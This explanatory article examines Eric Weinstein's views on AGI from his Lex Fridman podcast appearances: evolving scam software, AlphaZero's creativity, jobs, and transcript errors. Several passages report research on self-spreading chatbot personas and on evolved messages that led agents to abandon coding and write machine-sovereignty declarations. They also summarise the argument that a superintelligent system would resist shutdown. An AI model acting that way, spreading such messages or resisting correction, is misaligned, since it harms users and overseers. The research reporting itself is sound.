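# Eric Weinstein on artificial general intelligence in conversations with Lex Fridman

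## The two speakers and their four conversations

Eric Weinstein is an American mathematician and commentator. Between March 2019 and February 2021, he appeared four times on the podcast of Lex Fridman, a researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Weinstein is not an AI researcher, and he made most of his comments on AI in the first conversation. He disagreed less with people's fear of AI than with their idea of which development to watch for. He thought that unintelligent software could already do serious harm, that general machine intelligence was arriving gradually, and that human wisdom had fallen behind human tools.

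Weinstein has a doctorate in mathematics from Harvard, and in 2019 he was managing director of Thiel Capital, Peter Thiel's investment firm. On the web page for the first conversation, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Eric Weinstein*, Fridman also called him an economist and a physicist, and credited him with forming the "intellectual dark web", a loose group of public intellectuals that included the writer Sam Harris. Weinstein told Fridman on air that he wasn't a physicist, though he wished he were. He says that in 1983 and 1984 he saw theoretical physics going mad and decided it was safer to study the same objects from within mathematics. He has since attacked academic physics, especially string theory, and worked on Geometric Unity, his own proposal for a theory of everything.

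Some of this carries over into his remarks on AI. He describes software using terms from evolutionary biology and mathematics, rarely from machine learning, and he expects institutions to misjudge the situations they face.

Fridman works on robotics, autonomous vehicles and human-robot interaction, according to *Dr. Lex Fridman*, the Huberman Lab podcast's page for its interview with him. He began his own programme as the Artificial Intelligence Podcast. *Lexicap*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's archive of captions for the show, lists the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the AI textbook author Stuart Russell among the first fifteen guests. The guest after Weinstein was Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Weinstein was therefore an outsider on a specialist programme, and Fridman usually raised the field's own concerns.

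### The four episodes

All four conversations are titled *Eric Weinstein*, with different subtitles. Episode 16 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, from March 2019, is subtitled *Revolutionary Ideas in Science, Math, and Society*. It opens with the satirical songwriter Tom Lehrer, whom Weinstein counts among his teachers, and closes with advice about failure. In between, the two discuss nuclear weapons, nationalism, extra dimensions and the state of the universities. AI comes up early, when Fridman asks about machines that copy themselves. Weinstein answers with "artificial outtelligence", his name for unintelligent software that gets better at exploiting intelligent people. Fridman later brings up Harris's fears about AI, and Weinstein discusses the chess program AlphaZero in part of his reply.

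Two more passages in episode 16 deal with AI already in use. Fridman asks how often the algorithms that choose posts on Twitter should show people things they disagree with. Weinstein thinks this is a bad question. He could write a program that produced endless disagreeable statements, and nobody would need to read them. He wants to know why the company is pushing a particular statement at him and whether it might be true. Fridman suggests that the companies have only crude measures to work with, such as user engagement. Weinstein does not believe that people who can keep Gmail running without a break are so limited. He suspects them of optimizing for things they do not disclose, including political control, and he wants users to control the settings themselves, or at least see the algorithms. His evidence is thin, consisting of pictures he has seen of developers' screens and stories he has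 heard from inside the companies. He allows that some of the effect is emergent, meaning that nobody planned it.

The other passage is about jobs. Weinstein thinks people whose work is not highly repetitive "have a while to go", but that "for loops and while loops", the instructions that make a program repeat a step, threaten work that is repetitive and not very "generative". He says a person *has* a worker rather than being one, and also has a soul that needs dignity and purpose. For a time, the worker's wages could support the soul. He warns that if the market stops paying ordinary people enough for that, capitalists risk revolution, and he proposes coupling "hyper capitalism" to "hyper socialism".

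The test has not predicted well which jobs AI would reach. Mathematics is among the most generative kinds of work, yet on October 26, 2026 Fridman released an episode called *AI Crisis in Math*, according to the episode list at Summify's *Lex Fridman*. But Weinstein had qualified his claim. Seven years may count as "a while", and he stretched "repetitive" to cover tasks that never recur exactly but still have a looped character.

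The second conversation, *Eric Weinstein*, is episode 88 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, from April 2020. The two men recorded it during Passover, in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, and it runs more than two hours and forty minutes. Fridman's outline on the episode's page has twelve chapters, none with AI in its heading. The longest, at nearly 55 minutes, is on Geometric Unity. Others cover the pandemic, Elon Musk, MIT and Weinstein's years at Harvard.

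AI comes up briefly three times in episode 88, each time as a comparison. Early in the Geometric Unity chapter, Fridman says that students arrive at the great universities dreaming of working on intelligence and find departments building "little toys". Weinstein answers that nobody knows how to work on general intelligence directly, so researchers pick a related component on which they can at least make progress. He is drawing a parallel to physicists who avoid the theory of everything, and his claim is about academic incentives. He does not discuss whether the components might together add up to general intelligence.

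Later in the same chapter he compares two familiar stories. In one, people create a program that becomes self-aware and takes over; in the other, people are living inside a simulation. Weinstein says that these are the same story told from two ends. "We are the AGI", he concludes, and by learning the laws of physics, which he calls our source code, we may be trying to wake up. He adds that this could be humanity's "Skynet moment", after the computer system that turns on its makers in the *Terminator* films. He is talking about physics here and makes no forecast about machines. The third mention comes near the end, when Fridman says that many strangers email him the equivalent of a theory of everything for AI, and wonders how to tell which emails are worth his time. They immediately turn to why Weinstein himself sounds credible.

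By autumn 2020, AI had become even less prominent in their conversations. Episode 134 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Eric Weinstein: On the Nature of Good and Evil, Genius and Madness*, begins with the guitarist Eddie Van Halen, who had just died, then moves to Leonard Cohen's "Hallelujah" and the mixture of confidence and humility that a good interviewer needs. Computing comes up in this opening section only as a metaphor, when Weinstein compares a listener to a computer with an unintended open port for music.

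The fourth conversation is episode 163 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Eric Weinstein: Difficult Conversations, Freedom of Speech, and Physics*, from February 2021. Summify's summary of the episode, *Eric Weinstein*, includes AI among the subjects, but its first points are about physics, free speech on privately owned platforms, and government disclosures about UFOs.

Weinstein makes no other appearance in the first 277 episodes in Karpathy's list. He is also not a guest in episodes 455 to 464 in the Lex Fridman Podcast archive, or in episodes 483 to 504 in Summify's list, the last of which is from November 10, 2026. He could still have returned in the episodes between those ranges, 278 to 454 and 465 to 482.

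### The fear that Weinstein was answering

Neither man defines his terms in episode 16. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can do, rather than just one kind, such as chess. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than people at nearly every such task. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent ruin of humanity's future. This includes a future in which people survive but can never again decide anything important for themselves. AI is one possible source of existential risk, and nuclear war is an older one.

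Fridman introduces the fear as that of Weinstein's friend Sam Harris, who "hangs out with Elon [Musk]", and says it differs from the danger Weinstein has just been describing. The worry is that AI systems will become "super intelligent, much more intelligent than human beings". Weinstein cuts in at that point, so Fridman never reaches the part about losing control, which has to come from the wider debate.

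The argument goes roughly like this. Intelligence is something that physical systems do, brains included, so nothing in principle keeps it out of machines. Each improvement in AI is very valuable to whoever makes it, so the improvements will continue unless something stops them. Human ability is not a natural limit. Once machines can do the work of AI researchers, they may help to build their own successors, which could make the step from AGI to superintelligence a short one. A superintelligent system whose goals differed from what people wanted would be better at planning than anyone who tried to correct it or switch it off. It would not need to hate anyone to resist them, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that nobody can interrupt.

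Critics have mostly disputed the later steps. Some doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep rising. Others think that a very clever system would still have to wait for experiments, factories and people, or that trained software would not necessarily pursue stable goals of its own.

Weinstein takes none of these routes in episode 16. He says that the thing people have always feared creating is "getting closer and closer", but he objects to treating its arrival as the moment when the danger starts. He offers little support to people who find the case for superintelligence weak, and he also tells those who find it strong that they have been looking for the danger in the wrong place.

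### AI in March 2019

AI that month was impressive at some tasks. Programs recognized faces and objects in photographs, translated everyday text tolerably well and generated realistic pictures of people who did not exist. AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself, and AlphaStar, from the same laboratory, had beaten professional players at the video game StarCraft II. Self-driving cars carried passengers in a few places under narrow conditions. OpenAI had just announced GPT-2, a text generator that could write some plausible paragraphs before becoming incoherent, but was withholding the full version. Weinstein described similarly mixed abilities in episode 16, where he said software could turn a game's statistics into a convincing sports report but could not yet write lively prose about politics. Nearly all of these systems did one kind of job. The public could not yet hold a long,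 sensible conversation with a machine or have one write a substantial working program, and ChatGPT was more than three years away. Weinstein was therefore extrapolating from much less than a reader now might suppose when he said that AGI was already infiltrating people's lives.

### How far to trust the transcripts

The text of these conversations comes from Lexicap. Karpathy downloaded the audio of each episode and transcribed it with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. The captions do not name the speakers, and they contain mistakes. Most are harmless, such as "Teal Capital" for Thiel Capital, but a few could mislead. In the passage on jobs, the presidential candidate who wanted a universal basic income appears as Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher, when Fridman plainly meant Andrew Yang. Where Weinstein describes a letter from the physicist Edward Teller, who hoped to make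 war unthinkable, the captions have "make Warren thinkable".

Context usually shows who is speaking, but not always. Weinstein interrupts the question about superintelligent machines to say that "they already are and they're not". The captions then continue with the idea of machines "seen as a collective", as if he were still speaking. More likely, Fridman was offering an interpretation ("you mean"), and Weinstein answered only that he could mean all sorts of things. A reader who missed the change of speaker would credit Weinstein with a theory of collective machine intelligence that he did not put forward.

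Missing words are a worse problem, because the captions drop many short replies. In episode 16, Weinstein asks himself, "So am I worried about this general phenomena?" The next line begins "But I think", and the words in between are missing. A "yes" or "sure" would fit best before the "but", though "not really" is possible. Similarly, when Fridman suggests that he is more nervous than optimistic about self-replicating software, the captions go straight to a remark that people have not "really felt where we are", with no plain answer before it. Checking the recording is the only way to know what was said in these places. The captions are more reliable for Weinstein's longer statements. In one of these, he says he does not know whether his leading concern is AGI, a thermonuclear exchange or gene drives, which are engineered genes that spread themselves through a wild population.

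## Software that exploits people without being intelligent

Early in episode 16, Weinstein asked why people were "waiting to be terrified" by AGI when artificial life was already here and frightening enough. Artificial life means software that copies itself with variation and so can evolve. He called the dangerous kind artificial outtelligence. According to The Portal Wiki's *Artificial Outelligence*, he had defined it on Twitter nearly two years earlier, in May 2017, as an unintelligent computer system that "evolves by hijacking the minds it dupes & outwits".

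Weinstein had also written an essay about this idea for John Brockman, the founder of the website Edge. He told Fridman it was the only essay Brockman had invited from him and then refused. Brockman asked a large group of thinkers one question a year, and in 2015, 192 of them wrote about machines that think (The Marginalian, 2015). The essay would have suited that edition, but Weinstein did not say when he wrote it. The only reason mentioned on air for the refusal is that the essay may not have been well written.

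### How the argument runs

Weinstein says selection needs three things: variation within a population, heritability (offspring resemble their parents) and differential success (some variants leave more offspring than others). This part of his argument is standard. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) likewise says that evolution does not require DNA, cells or biological life.

Machines rarely meet these conditions, because they do not reproduce. In the Lex Fridman Podcast clip of this passage, Weinstein gives the example of a car. He compares its frame to a skeleton and its onboard computer to a nervous system, and says it even has a digestive system of sorts, but cars do not make other cars. A running program, however, can call a command, often named "spawn", that starts a new process, and Weinstein says this amounts to a reproductive system.

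Spawning alone is not enough, though. The command starts whatever program the programmer names, which need not be a copy of the parent, and a copy is normally exact. Selection cannot act on identical copies, so somebody has to add a step that alters them, and the altered programs have to keep running.

Weinstein then looks for cases in nature where something unintelligent deceives something intelligent. His first is *Ophrys*, a group of orchids whose lowest petal resembles a female bee or wasp and whose scent resembles the female's pheromone. A male that tries to mate with the petal picks up pollen and carries it to the next flower that fools him. The plant is pollinated without using energy to make nectar. His second case is *Lampsilis*, a mussel in the clear streams of Missouri, which displays a flap of flesh that looks like a small fish. When a bass bites the flap, larvae enter its mouth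 and clamp onto its gills. They live there as parasites and later drop off somewhere else.

Weinstein's biology is broadly right, but some details need correcting. Scent matters more in *Ophrys* than his emphasis on the petal suggests, since males will try to mate with crude dummies that smell right. The mussel carries its larvae in its gills, next to the lure, rather than inside it. He also describes an "arms race" in which the victims get smarter too. That can happen, but his argument does not depend on it, because lures can improve even if the victim never changes.

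The lures improve because bass avoid the fake minnows they can recognize, and mussels with those fakes have fewer young. Over many generations, the bass's eyesight shapes the lure. Weinstein wrote on Twitter a few weeks after the episode came out that "The Bass designs false fish". A victim's intelligence is therefore poor protection, since rejecting the bad lures leaves the better ones to multiply. Software would not need AGI to exploit people in this way, because it would be "sufficient for us to outwit ourselves".

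The software version is a program that sends "Nigerian" scam letters. Whenever somebody sends it Bitcoin, the payment helps show which parts of the letter to keep and which to vary or throw away. The program does not need to understand English, money or people.

An invented example, not Weinstein's, gives an idea of the speed. Suppose that 1% of the letters contain a phrase that makes them earn 1.5 times as much as the rest, and that the program copies letters in proportion to their earnings. The ratio of letters with the phrase to letters without it starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.5 each generation, so after *n* generations it is 1.5ⁿ/99. The phrase is in about 47% of the letters after 11 generations and about 57% after 12. A program that sent one batch a day would therefore have the phrase in most of its letters in less than two weeks, even if nobody knew why the phrase worked.

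Chance would matter more in a real scam. If an ordinary letter earns money once in 10,000 tries and the program sends a million letters, the 10,000 with the better phrase will bring in 1.5 payments on average. About 22% of the time they will bring in none, and the phrase will disappear in the first generation. Sending bigger batches or waiting longer before discarding anything would make this less likely.

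Weinstein adds one more ingredient, which he takes from the immune system. The immune system must respond to germs the body has never encountered, and it does so with a small set of parts that it can combine to fit almost any shape. He calls such a set "spanning", a term from linear algebra for vectors whose combinations reach every point in a space. A scam program that could vary only the sum it asked for would soon run out of improvements, whereas one that could recombine words freely could in principle produce any letter. His "nightmare machine" combines a parasitic system, the three conditions for selection and a spanning set. He passes a little quickly over the difference between being able to produce every letter and finding the ones that work, since selection finds only those it can reach through a series of letters that each earn some money.

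### Fridman's replies

Fridman first replied that programmers do not commonly let software modify itself. Weinstein answered that self-modifying code was "available now". Fridman then brought up personalization in Gmail. He said that Gmail adapts to each user but the company holds all the information centrally, whereas Weinstein seemed to mean a separate entity under its own selective pressures. Weinstein responded with the example of the immune system, which explains how a program could vary widely but not who controls it. Fridman was drawing a contrast more than raising an objection, but his contrast suggests a good objection, which is that a central operator can inspect the variants and stop the process.

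Fridman's third reply was that the mechanism is powerful and might produce something good rather than end in parasitism. Weinstein accepted much of this. He said the line between parasitism and symbiosis was unclear, and asked whether Fridman was "infected" by his own mitochondria, the structures that power our cells and descend from free-living bacteria. He said predators and parasites have driven much of human evolution, and he did not know whether to be angry at them or thank them. On this view, the outcome depends on why a program gets copied. Weinstein's scam letters get copied because they take people's money, but a program could also get copied because it is useful.

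Fridman offered his own example of Facebook and Google, which want to influence how their users behave in order to sell things. Weinstein repeated his recipe without discussing the example, though a recommendation feed fits the recipe fairly well. Posts vary, people imitate the successful ones, and the ranking software shows more of whatever held attention. A feed could become manipulative in this way without anyone planning it.

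But when they returned to feeds later in the episode, Weinstein insisted that somebody was planning what the feeds did. He was suspicious about what the companies optimize for, and he also complained about hardware, asking why his devices could all listen to him, why their cameras had no physical shutter, and why software controlled the light that shows a camera is on. Fridman said he hoped the companies were discussing privacy. "It's about social control", Weinstein replied, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast captions. He added that anyone who thought intention was completely absent was "a child".

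He is probably right that the effect is partly intended and partly emergent, but that is a very safe claim, and a missing shutter could equally come from thrift or indifference. The claim also fits poorly with outtelligence, which is interesting because it explains manipulation without a manipulator. The remedy depends on the cause, since outsiders have to expose or restrain a company that intends to control people, while a well-meaning company that causes the effect unintentionally has to change how its software measures success.

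### The versions of 2017 and 2025

Weinstein had made most of this argument before, in a five-and-a-half-minute video for Big Think, which publishes short talks by experts. The Portal Wiki's *AI Can Now Self-Reproduce* dates the video to May 22, 2017, the day before his definition on Twitter. The video includes the car, the spawn command and the orchid. He said that AI proper had not arrived yet, but that he could not find anything outtelligence still lacked, since self-modifying code existed and Bitcoin could supply the reward. He worried about evolving programs that people could not easily terminate.

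He sounded calmer in the Big Think transcript, however. "In this framework I don't see an existential risk", he said, and he thought his friends who feared that machine intelligence would be humanity's last invention probably did not need to worry. Outtelligence might even help as a "warning shot", an early scare that got people to work on the larger problem. By 2019 he was calling it terrifying and no longer reassuring people. The two views are compatible, because a parasite can do a lot of damage without wiping out its hosts, and a program that depended on people's payments could not survive without them.

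In March 2025, in a conversation with the astronomer Avi Loeb, he applied the idea to chatbots. He said a chatbot is "basically just linear algebra", but users reward it by praising it and punish it by moving to another model. This leaves out the company's role, since praise in a chat does not change the underlying model unless the company trains on it or considers it when choosing what to release.

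### What could stop it

The first obstacle is that random changes usually break code. Altering one instruction in an ordinary program often makes it crash or do nothing useful. The scam program partly avoids this problem because it can leave its own code alone and vary only the letters, and a clumsy letter can still be sent and read. But even the letters can change too often. In the example above, if random changes removed the useful phrase from a third or more of its copies, the phrase would lose its whole advantage, since 1.5 × 2/3 = 1.

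Tom Ray, an ecologist, showed in 1990 that evolving code was possible. His system, Tierra, was a simulated computer with only 32 instructions, which he designed so that altered programs would often still run. He put in a program of 80 instructions that copied itself, added random errors, and had a routine called the "reaper" remove old and faulty programs when memory filled up. Ray wrote none of the programs that followed. Before long, some with 45 instructions had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Programs that resisted these parasites spread next, followed by others that exploited the parasites.

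Tierra is a good precedent for half of Weinstein's argument, that unintelligent software can evolve into parasites. But these parasites exploited other programs, not people, and no human judgement shaped them. They evolved in a world that Ray had built to make evolution easy, and their code could not run on an ordinary computer.

The second obstacle is that people can switch programs off. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry address this in an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Its abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Chatbots in 2025 fit the breeder scenario. Weinstein's scam program fits the ecosystem scenario because its victims determine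 which letters survive.

The three authors share Weinstein's view that AI can be dangerous before AGI arrives. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, they reason that efficient self-replicating AI would eventually divert resources that people need to survive, such as energy. They are much more alarmed than Weinstein was in 2017. In a release from HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI could "replace or at least dominate humans", and the authors want AI reproduction to stay under complete, centralized human control.

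For now people mostly have that control. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that, at least at first, humans will decide which AI systems get computing resources and so which lineages grow. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied to the PNAS paper that July in *Domesticated, not feral*. The rest of his title, as quoted in *Is evolvable AI a threat?*, calls evolvable AI "not yet a Darwinian threat". The best answer to Weinstein's claim that nothing was missing in 2017 is that a program needs a computer, which somebody usually owns and pays for. A scam program that earned Bitcoin could try to rent its own computer, so the payments matter more than Weinstein suggested.

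The third obstacle is that people learn. Weinstein allowed for this, since learning eliminates the weaker lures. But unlike bass, which cannot warn one another about mussels, people can publish a description of a scam. An email provider can also block a letter for all its users at once, perhaps before the next generation of letters goes out.

### Scams and spreading personas

Weinstein did not point to a working example of his scam program in any of these three accounts. Criminals now use language models to write fluent letters and keep up conversations with victims, so the harm he had in mind is real. The mechanism is usually different, though, because a capable model writes the message and a person collects the money and decides what to try next. Such a scam can be persuasive on the first attempt, without any prior selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) makes a useful distinction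 here between Darwinian evolution, which in AI means selection among existing variants, and change that an agent directs.

A closer match appeared in 2025. Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, examined at least hundreds of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had "awakened" a persona in a chatbot, most often ChatGPT 4o. Many of these users then posted manifestos on the persona's behalf. They also shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chats, and "spores", stored descriptions that could restore a particular persona. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5, and they worked about half the time.

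All three of Weinstein's conditions could be present. Seeds differ, a seed tends to produce the kind of persona it describes, and people pass on the seeds that impress them. Lopez considers most cases parasitic because the personas reinforce false beliefs, though most did not involve psychosis. Lopez also thinks the pattern most likely emerged without a plan. The evidence for selection is weak, however, because Lopez read public posts by hand and did not measure whether the more effective seeds spread more than the others. OpenAI's changes to its product explain much of the timing. Cases jumped around the end of March 2025, when it updated 4o, and fell off in August, when it retired the model.

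The response to 4o's shutdown bears on whether people can simply switch such software off. OpenAI was able to shut the model down, but some of the people Lopez would call hosts did not want it to. Users grieved for 4o and campaigned for its return, and OpenAI brought it back within days.

A commenter on the post objected to the word "parasitic", arguing that people who believe they are helping a trapped mind are acting out of misguided altruism, and that calling them infected ignores that belief. Another replied that personas claiming to be sentient would spread whether or not the claim was true. The first commenter answered that nobody can predict which texts will spread without knowing *why* people pass them on. This is also a fair criticism of Weinstein's theory, which predicts that lures will improve but gives little idea of what the successful ones will look like.

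*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's post, tries to derive predictions from the analogy. It treats the underlying pattern of information as the parasite and the persona as a symptom, so a sincerely kind persona could still belong to a pattern that spreads by harming people. It argues that patterns that rely on a long private relationship should become milder, because they depend on a user who can function. Patterns that spread through public posts or the training data of later models can do more damage without dying out. The post predicted distinct strains within a year or so, and said that if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection.

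"Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, may be a precedent for the training-data route. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) collected 4,536 fairy tales from 12 models. Some tales came from models playing Sydney under the original instructions, and others from models relying only on traces of Sydney in their training data.

Selection is easier to see in an experiment. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) evolved messages that spread between AI agents. The researchers put six agents on a shared coding project and instructed one of them to promote a belief, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI over humans. A language model rewrote the instructions each generation, guided by scores for how well earlier versions had spread. In one of the more dramatic results, agents running on Gemini 3 Flash abandoned their coding and wrote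 declarations of machine sovereignty into their memory files.

The team also passed messages along chains of up to ten agents, wiping each agent's chat history between sessions. Some messages kept spreading just as well even as they lost their original content. A doctrine of American dominance turned into a remark about depending on the x86/Linux infrastructure that the agents ran on. This kind of drift follows from Weinstein's logic, since a message only has to be copied, whatever it says. The experiment still differs from artificial outtelligence because a capable model wrote the variants with the aim of making them spread, and because the victims were other AI agents.

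The paper also found defences that Weinstein's orchid and mussel examples do not suggest. A brief warning in an agent's instructions gave it nearly total immunity. In the coding project, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the AI supremacy message altogether. For the chains, the team evolved its harmful messages on Gemini 3 Flash because Haiku tended to reject them outright. In Weinstein's examples, a lure improves because victims fall for the better versions. If victims reject every version, none does better than another, and selection cannot improve the lure.

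## Whether AGI is near and whether machines can be creative

Weinstein gave no date for AGI in episode 16 of the Lex Fridman Podcast. The only long timescale he mentioned, "300, 500 years", was for the end of the human situation as people know it, and he did not tie it to AI. He said on the podcast that he disliked the idea that "we're waiting for AGI", because AGI was already "slowly infiltrating our lives".

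He compared this with the consciousness of *C. elegans*, a worm with roughly 300 neurons. He did not think people should treat the worm as non-conscious just because it has so few. It might have a very low level of consciousness, since nobody understands what these things mean as they scale up. In the same way, a program might have a very low level of general intelligence.

The comparison is more convincing for the worm than for the program. There is no agreed test for consciousness, and a worm cannot report anything, so it is reasonable to guess that it has a faint amount. General ability is easier to test, by giving one system many different tasks, and most AI systems of 2019 could have done only one. Being low on the scale also doesn't mean a system will move up it, since the worm has survived with about 300 neurons for a very long time.

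Weinstein made two claims. The first is that if AGI means being able to do *most* intellectual tasks, there is no exact day on which it begins. The second is a forecast that general ability will spread slowly, which doesn't follow from the first. Night has no exact starting minute either, but it gets dark fast in the tropics, and people can still predict that it will be dark by midnight.

Between 2019 and 2026, text generators went from writing a few coherent paragraphs to holding long conversations, then to writing working programs, then to doing research mathematics, and people used each version while the next was in development. The forecast would have looked worse if progress had stalled for decades, or if a system had gone in a few weeks from doing very little to doing most of what people can do, but neither happened. "Infiltrating" describes this progress well, though "slowly" is accurate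 only if seven years counts as slow.

His evidence at the time was weaker than his conclusion. The sports reports that software wrote from statistics were not new. The Associated Press had been publishing automated ones on minor-league baseball since 2016. Such programs mostly filled in templates. If the winning run came in the last inning, for example, the program picked an opening about a late victory. Weinstein inferred that many tasks people had thought required general intelligence do not. That is true, but it also means that a machine-written sports story is no sign that general intelligence is arriving. Adding a chess program to a template writer covers two tasks but doesn't help with a third. GPT-2 would have been a better example, because it could already make crude attempts at summarizing and translating even though OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word.

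### AlphaZero's brilliancies

Weinstein's other example was chess. He had once asked on the question site Quora for the greatest brilliancy a computer had ever produced, and got few answers. A brilliancy is a game or combination admired for its daring and beauty. He said computers had been "great positional monsters" but had lacked flair and soul. (Chess players more often made the opposite complaint about early programs, that they calculated tactics well but understood positions badly.) He thought AlphaZero had changed this lack of flair, and he now saw "poetry" of a high order within the narrow rules of chess.

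Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explained in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero started with the rules and no human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a value between −1 (certain loss) and 1 (certain win). Before each move in training, the program ran 800 simulations of how play might continue. These favoured moves that had turned out well so far, along with moves that the network gave a high probability but the search had barely tried. The program then chose a move according to how often the search had visited each one.

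Each finished game gave a result *z* of 1, 0 or −1. Training pushed *v* towards *z* and the network's move probabilities **p** towards **π**, the proportions in which the search had visited the moves. It did this by reducing (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p**, plus a small penalty for large network weights. As the network improved, so did the search, which then gave the network better moves to imitate.

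After training for about four hours on thousands of specialized chips, AlphaZero played better than Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew 72. Critics said the conditions had handicapped Stockfish. In a 1,000-game test the next year, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. Weinstein's favourite example of AGI creeping in therefore progressed very suddenly, although only at one kind of task. This was possible because AlphaZero could make its own training data by playing, which most systems cannot do. In episode 163 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Weinstein remarked that a deep learning system trained only on white faces would get confused.

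The training method also helps explain the flair. Older engines scored positions with formulas written by people that gave heavy weight to the pieces on the board, so a sacrifice scored badly unless the search found what it would gain. AlphaZero estimates only the average result, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Suppose a quiet move leads to a win 20% of the time, a draw 70% and a loss 10%, while a sacrifice leads to a win 45% of the time, a draw 30% and a loss 25%. The quiet move is worth 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 and the sacrifice is worth 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. AlphaZero would choose the sacrifice, even though it makes losing more than twice as likely.

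Whether this counts as creativity depends on whether the word refers to how something was made or to how good and new it is. Weinstein judged by the moves, relying on what grandmasters said about them. DeepMind (2018), which built AlphaZero, reported that the program rediscovered familiar human ideas about openings, king safety and pawn structure before adding its own. It also quoted the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who admired how the program's pieces "swarm around the opponent's king", though DeepMind was choosing quotations about its own product.

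Better evidence came in 2023 from *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. Researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero's network and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters called some of the ideas "clever" and others "something new" or "not natural". After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four did better on new positions that used the same concepts. The sample was tiny, and practice may explain some of the improvement, but the result suggests that AlphaZero's moves contained ideas people could learn, not only long calculations.

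Surprise has proved easier to measure than beauty. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) trained a model to compose chess positions and rewarded it using statistics from chess engines, including signs that the winning move was hard to see. The share of its positions that counted as counter-intuitive rose from 0.22% to 2.5%. In a companion review, *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (2025), Sadler and two other experts chose their favourites from a booklet of AI-generated puzzles. They found plenty to like but rarely agreed on which were best, so a programmer who wanted to reward a model for beauty would first have to decide whose taste to use.

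### Mathematics and prose in 2026

By the end of 2026, AI's achievements were no longer limited to games with narrow rules, such as chess. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 167-year-old conjecture says that the error in a standard estimate of the number of primes up to *x* grows not much faster than the square root of *x*. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day. It is 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code that people had ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

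According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge himself guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That suggestion may well be what Weinstein would call a brilliancy. The proof as a whole isn't one yet, because people cannot follow it the way a chess player can replay one of AlphaZero's sacrifices in a few minutes and see its point. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran past 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him as calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

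Lean is also a restricted set of rules, in a way. It determines which steps are valid, as the rules of chess determine which moves are legal. But the rules of chess also define the board, the pieces and the goal, whereas a mathematician has to find the useful concepts. Weinstein's cautious phrase about a "very restricted" set of rules was accurate in 2019, but it would now leave out the most impressive cases.

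The limit he saw in political prose has also gone, and a chatbot will now write a lively column for any party on request. Readers often like machine writing when they do not know that a machine wrote it. In 2024 Brian Porter and Édouard Machery, of the University of Pittsburgh, gave non-expert readers poems by ChatGPT 3.5 and by famous poets. The readers could not reliably tell them apart, and on average they rated the machine's poems higher. The researchers suspected that this was because the machine's poems were simpler and easier to understand. The study is good evidence that machines can please ordinary readers, but weaker evidence that they can write great poetry.

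A machine can check automatically whether it has won a chess game or whether Lean accepts a proof. The only test of a political essay is people's opinions, and a model that learns from those may simply learn to be agreeable. I expect this difference to matter more than the one between narrow and general tasks.

### Repetitive work

It also bears on Weinstein's warning that "for loops and while loops" threatened repetitive jobs. A while loop repeats a step as long as some condition holds. A search for a formal proof can be a while loop that changes the attempt and tries again as long as Lean rejects it. Every attempt may be new, but the procedure repeats, so Weinstein's wide definition of repetitive work could include part of mathematics. That reading makes his claim easier to defend but much less useful, because hardly anybody in 2019 would have warned mathematicians that loops threatened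 their work.

The evidence on employment is mixed. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford estimated from payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations since the technology became widespread. Customer service was among the most exposed occupations, as Weinstein's test would predict, but so was software development. Older workers in the same occupations had mostly kept their jobs. Experience seems to have protected people at least as well as variety did, though other causes, such as hiring cuts in the technology industry, are hard to rule out.

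Weinstein was more interested in what would happen to people whose work stopped paying. He distinguished between being a worker and having one, an idea from object-oriented programming, where a programmer can define one thing as a kind of another or as having another as a part. If a person is a worker, someone whose labour is worth nothing is worth nothing, but if the worker is only part of the person, that part can lose its market value while the person still needs dignity, meaning and a family.

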